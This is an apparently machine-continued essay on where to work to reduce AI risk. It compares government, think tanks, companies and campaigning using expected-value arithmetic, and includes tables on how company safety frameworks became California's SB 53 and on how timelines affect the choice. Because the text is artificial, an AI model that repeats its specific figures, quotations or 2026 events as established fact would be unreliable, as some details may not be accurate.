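On average, each project removes 0.02 per cent of the total risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent, either project would lower it by 1 in 50,000.

The law would do 20 times as much good as the safeguard, but the company project is 20 times as likely to make the difference, so the two projects do equal good in expectation. If the government project raised the chance of the law by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would be twice as good as the company project, and at 0.05 points it would be half as good. If it cost three times as much as the company project, it would need to raise the chance by 0.3 points to do as much good for the money.

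The calculation so far treats the two projects as separate, but company practice can affect the law. If legislators saw from the safeguard that a rule was workable, and the chance of the law rose by 0.05 points as a result, the company project's benefit would grow by 0.0001, or half. If they instead concluded that companies were already handling the problem, and the chance fell by 0.1 points, the project's whole benefit would disappear.

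### Which of these numbers anyone can estimate

A project's cost is easy to estimate, and forecasters can reasonably guess whether a measure would happen anyway. About 2 per cent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law, and a forecaster can adjust that figure for a bill's sponsors, opponents and the calendar.

The effect of a single project is much harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* warns that several groups may claim partial credit for the same result, and that a bill can fail at a dozen points for reasons unrelated to anyone's work.

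80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) tried to estimate a limit on one official's influence by dividing the federal government's discretionary budget by the number of officials. It got $4.6 million a year for each federal employee in Washington and $425 million for each political appointee. Those figures imply a budget of about $1.7 trillion, but the guide gives $1.2 trillion, which would yield about $3.2 million and $300 million. The method also counts the same money several times, because an appointee and the appointee's staff share one budget, and it doesn't estimate the chance of passing a law.

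Election work is easier to assess, because researchers can measure how many votes a campaign tactic gains. Suppose a race could end anywhere between a 5,000-vote defeat and a 5,000-vote victory, with every margin equally likely. A campaign worker who gains 100 votes has a 1 per cent chance of changing who wins. To match the 0.1 points in the example, the winner would have to make the law 10 points more likely than the loser would. That is a lot to expect of one of 435 representatives, though less so of someone like Scott Wiener, who wrote two of the main state bills on AI safety.

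Nobody can measure how much a law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Experts can offer judgements, and simple arithmetic can rule some of them out. If one developer accounts for 20 per cent of the total risk, a safeguard used only by that developer can't reduce the total by more than 20 per cent. To reduce the total by 1 per cent, the safeguard would have to cut that developer's share by 5 per cent.

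Uncertainty also changes the comparison. If the government project is equally likely to raise the chance of the law passing by 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point, the average is 0.37 points, nearly four times the break-even figure. Someone who used only the middle guess would call the projects equal. But political work can also do harm, so a realistic range should include some negative numbers.

### What each place contributes

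| Place to work | Binding regulation | Treaties | Public research | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and agencies | Pass, detail and enforce the rules | Approve treaties and apply them at home | Approve and spend the money | Much depends on which party holds power |
| Government AI institutes | Test models and advise regulators | Develop tests that other countries might accept | Choose and manage grants | Often need developers' permission to test |
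| Diplomacy | Little | Negotiates the terms | Agrees how countries share costs | Few posts, and leaders make the main decisions |
| Think tanks and law drafting | Supply analysis and legal text | Supply draft terms and host unofficial talks | Design programmes | Governments ignore most proposals |
| Technical work on evaluation and verification | Produces tests that a law can require | Produces ways to check compliance | Carries out the research | Does little if nobody adopts the results |
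| Companies | Show which safeguards are practical | Help design checks on data centres | Provide models and some money | Most jobs help to speed up AI |
| Public campaigning | Brings votes and pressure | Makes it costlier for leaders to refuse | Builds support for spending | Can discredit the cause |

For people who want to work in Congress, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* suggests Senate offices over House offices, committees over individual members' offices, and the majority party over the minority. Since November's elections, the preference for the majority party favours Democratic offices. Strong performers can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years, and most roles require few formal credentials.

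80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend a junior civil service job at an agency as a first step, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. Political appointees have more influence, but they almost always need ties to the president's party and lose their jobs when it loses the White House. Most federal jobs are also open only to American citizens.

A person may have more influence working in state government than in federal government. States move faster than Congress, and fewer people compete for the jobs. State staffs are also smaller and have less technical expertise, so one capable hire can matter a great deal. However, Congress could override state laws.

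A junior diplomat can't make the American or Chinese president want a treaty, so a newcomer may contribute more by solving a problem that negotiators will face later, such as how to compare two countries' safety tests. People outside government can also join unofficial talks, as Chinese and Western scientists have.

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* moved governance above technical safety research in its list of careers. Its reasons included governments' greater willingness to act, industry resistance to new rules, and experts' growing enthusiasm for technical work that informs policy.

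Technical work on testing models and monitoring data centres is unusually likely to stay useful even if political predictions turn out to be wrong. A reliable test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would be useful to a company, a private assessor, a regulator or a treaty inspector, so its value doesn't depend on which of them ends up in charge. The same is true of methods for checking what a data centre is doing. Such tools are also in short supply. Reuel and colleagues found that many policies relied on tools that didn't exist.

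Think tanks are riskier. *The US AI policy landscape* quotes Andrew Selee, a former think tank executive, as saying that if they are judged by whether they get policy adopted, "most would probably fail most of the time". In 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, several experts warn that much research on AI governance may prove useless. But researchers cost little compared with the size of the decisions they occasionally influence, so a high failure rate doesn't rule out think tank work.

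### Objections to government work

One objection is that Washington is already full of people working on AI. The guides themselves call state politics less saturated, which suggests federal politics is more crowded. Crowding matters because someone who takes a popular job displaces another candidate. If that candidate would have achieved 80 per cent as much, a person who seems to raise the chance of a law by 0.1 points adds only 0.02 points.

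Other evidence suggests the opposite. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations and concluded that the field neglected communication and the kind of policy advocacy that gets ideas implemented. *AI safety advocacy*, published by 80,000 Hours, cites a survey of the field's leaders in which advocacy ranked as the most under-resourced area relative to its importance. Dickens and 80,000 Hours both had some reason to find gaps, since Dickens was writing for an organisation looking for new projects and 80,000 Hours exists to direct people into such work. Both findings could be right even if some jobs in Washington are crowded.

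Partisanship is a more definite drawback, because a donation to one party can close off many jobs under the other. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees had made 302 campaign donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor. That implies about 70 donors, some of whom may have made it harder for themselves to advise a future administration. If AI safety becomes associated with one party, people who never donated will lose some of these opportunities too.

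Government work can also do harm, because officials can have large effects and bad policies are hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours cites American opioid laws from 2016 and 2018, which mainly addressed prescriptions, while deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl. An AI law could likewise reduce an older danger while falsely reassuring people about a newer one.

The risk that a policy does harm is a strong reason to be careful about which policies to support, but a weak reason for cautious people to avoid working in government. If the people who worry most about mistakes stay out, fewer officials will be looking for mistakes. Mid-level and senior officials told 80,000 Hours that they more often did good by stopping harmful policies than by starting good ones.

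### The case for working inside companies

AI companies have the unreleased models, the computing power and many of the people who understand the models. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised August 2024) argues that some safety, security and policy jobs at these companies may be among the best available. A researcher there can test a safeguard on the newest system, and someone designing the company's safety rules can talk to the people who will have to follow them.

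Employees can also put pressure on their employer. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on military targeting, and Google ended the work. But Google has since agreed to let the American government use its models for all lawful purposes, so the victory didn't last. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* warns that employees' influence "may disappear soon". One plausible reason is that a company whose AI does most of its research has less to fear from researchers who threaten to leave.

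The main argument against working at an AI company is that most jobs there, and even some safety research, help the company build more powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the usual defence that someone else would take the job anyway, because a company that offers someone a job presumably thinks they will do it better than the next candidate.

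Employees may also lose some of their independence. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Shares that become more valuable can make people stay after they have stopped believing in the work, and colleagues can gradually influence an employee's view of the risks.

In the break-even example, a good safety job inside a company might raise the chance that the company adopts a safeguard by far more than 2 points. A sales job there might do nothing for the safeguard and speed up the next model. So the case for company work applies only to particular jobs.

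### How company frameworks became law

A safeguard that one company adopts may later become a legal duty for all of them. The best example is the safety framework.

| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic |
| By May 2024 | Similar frameworks | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| May 2024 | Promise at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks | Sixteen companies, at a meeting that governments organised |
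| February to September 2024 | SB 1047 passes the legislature, but the governor vetoes it | Senator Wiener, California's legislature and Governor Newsom |
| January 2025 | SB 53 begins as a placeholder bill | Wiener and three advocacy groups |
| June 2025 | Report recommends transparency and protection for whistleblowers | Experts whom Newsom had asked for an alternative |
| September 2025 | SB 53 becomes law | California's legislature and Newsom |
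| After September 2025 | New York and Illinois pass related laws | State legislatures |

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was an early attempt at binding AI regulation. It would have required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol before it began training a large model. But the bill's audit and shutdown rules went further than what companies had generally agreed to.

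After the veto, Wiener's office tried again with much of the same coalition. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the groups behind SB 53. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced on 7 January and signed on 29 September. To get the bill passed, Wiener limited its main duties to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits.

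Companies' existing practice became an argument for California's SB 53. A press release from the California Senate pointed out that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that the major developers had made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

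This makes it harder to argue that voluntary frameworks are simply a substitute for law. California legislators cited the frameworks as proof that a legal duty was practical, although opponents could have used them to argue that the state didn't need to act. SB 53 probably also influenced the frameworks, since some companies may have been preparing for a law they expected. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025, when the bill was moving through the legislature.

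But company practice also seems to have limited what the law could demand. California passed SB 53, which stayed close to that practice, after SB 1047 went well beyond it and failed. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group complains that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework.

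In a post on how it would comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law meant companies' commitments couldn't be "abandoned quietly". The law does allow a company to abandon a commitment, but requires it to publish and explain the change. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards.

Whistleblower protection is the clearest case where SB 53 went further than companies had. A company can promise not to punish employees who speak out, but only a legislature can give them a right they can enforce in court. OpenAI's agreements with departing staff suggest that some companies wouldn't have made even that promise. This part of the law drew more on the expert panel and advocates than on any safety framework.

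European negotiators agreed on the AI Act's main duties in December 2023, only three months after Anthropic published its policy, so company frameworks can't have had much influence on them. The frameworks became useful later, when officials needed a practical way for developers to show that they were complying. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The legal duty to reduce risk would probably have existed without Anthropic's policy, though the required documents might have been different.

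On this evidence, company work can prepare the way for a law, but someone still has to turn that work into legislation. If the work on early frameworks made a law like SB 53 5 percentage points more likely, and such a law cuts the total risk by 1 per cent, the expected reduction is 0.0005 of the total risk, two and a half times the value of the company project in the example. The 5 points are a guess, and one successful case can't show how often legislators treat voluntary practice as a reason to do nothing.

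### Windows of opportunity

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments ignore an idea for years and then suddenly adopt it. He described three mostly independent streams. People come to see something as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes long before anyone asks for them. Elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it may soon close if nobody connects a proposal to the problem.

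Some opportunities to pass laws arise suddenly. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. It moved so fast partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of those powers for years. Civil liberties groups think the law went much too far. Such opportunities are also dangerous, because politicians in a hurry may adopt whatever proposal is ready, even a bad one.

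Preparing a proposal early can therefore be valuable even if it looks hopeless. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a window for an AI law opens in the next two years, and that having a well-drafted bill ready would then raise the chance of a good law by 5 percentage points. Drafting the bill would raise the overall chance by 0.5 points, five times what the government project needed to break even.

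The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, benefited from starting early. Its researchers began studying export controls and related subjects in 2019, when few policymakers were interested in AI. When interest grew, they were ready to testify to Congress, and the think tank's founding director became a technology adviser to the president.

In Kingdon's terms, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave American politicians a problem, the FRONTIER Act gave them a proposal, and the November elections changed the politics. It still isn't clear that this is a window for passing a federal law, because the president could veto the bill. Kingdon's account is more useful for deciding what to prepare than for predicting when a law will pass, since windows are much easier to identify afterwards.

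Elections have the advantage of a fixed date. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* treats the next presidential race as a possible opening, although it cites polling in which AI wasn't among the issues voters considered most important. But in November's exit poll, most voters said that AI and data centres had mattered a lot to their choice. The two results are compatible because a voter can care a lot about AI but more about the price of food. A candidate could take up AI safety to please such voters and then drop it if the economy worsened.

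### Short and long timelines

The best place to work also depends on how soon very dangerous AI might arrive, because companies can act much faster than legislatures. The table gives the chance that a measure takes effect before such AI arrives, assuming a constant 10 or 40 per cent chance of arrival in each year that it hasn't already arrived. The delays before measures take effect are rough guesses.

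| Measure | Time to take effect | In time, if the yearly chance is 10% | In time, if the yearly chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safeguard | 3 months | 97% | 88% |
| Executive order | 6 months | 95% | 77% |
| State law | 1 year | 90% | 60% |
| Federal law | 3 years | 73% | 22% |
| Treaty | 6 years | 53% | 5% |

If a measure is worthless when it comes too late, these delays raise the break-even figure for the government project. With a 10 per cent chance each year that time runs out, the project would have to raise the chance of a federal law by about 0.13 percentage points instead of 0.1. With a 40 per cent chance, it would need about 0.41 points.

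This supports the view that company practice matters most in the near term. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years should probably give a lot of weight to how developers handle their existing models and to what a president could order. State laws would still be worth some effort, but a comprehensive treaty would very likely come too late.

Over longer periods, law has the advantage over voluntary safeguards, which may not last. Anthropic's original commitment to pause lasted two years and five months. A statute is harder to repeal than a voluntary commitment is to drop, and it covers developers that don't exist yet. A treaty takes the longest, but someone who expects to have 15 years can wait for one.

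The delays aren't fixed, though. After a serious accident, Congress might pass a law in weeks, and the two superpowers might agree to things they would refuse today. This is a reason to keep some people working on federal laws and treaties even if dangerous AI seems close, in the hope that a crisis speeds up politics and leaves enough time for the new rules to take effect.

Timelines also affect how people should train. If the most important decisions will come in the next three to five years, *The US AI policy landscape* recommends shorter degrees, fellowships that place people directly in government, and jobs with members of Congress. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* makes a similar case for campaign work, where a newcomer can start within months and see the result within a year or two. A long doctorate makes more sense for someone who expects the decisions to come later.

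People who are unsure where to work can build skills that transfer between employers. Jade Leung, for example, led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. But a government or an independent evaluator may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in an AI developer, so anyone planning such a move may need to sell them.
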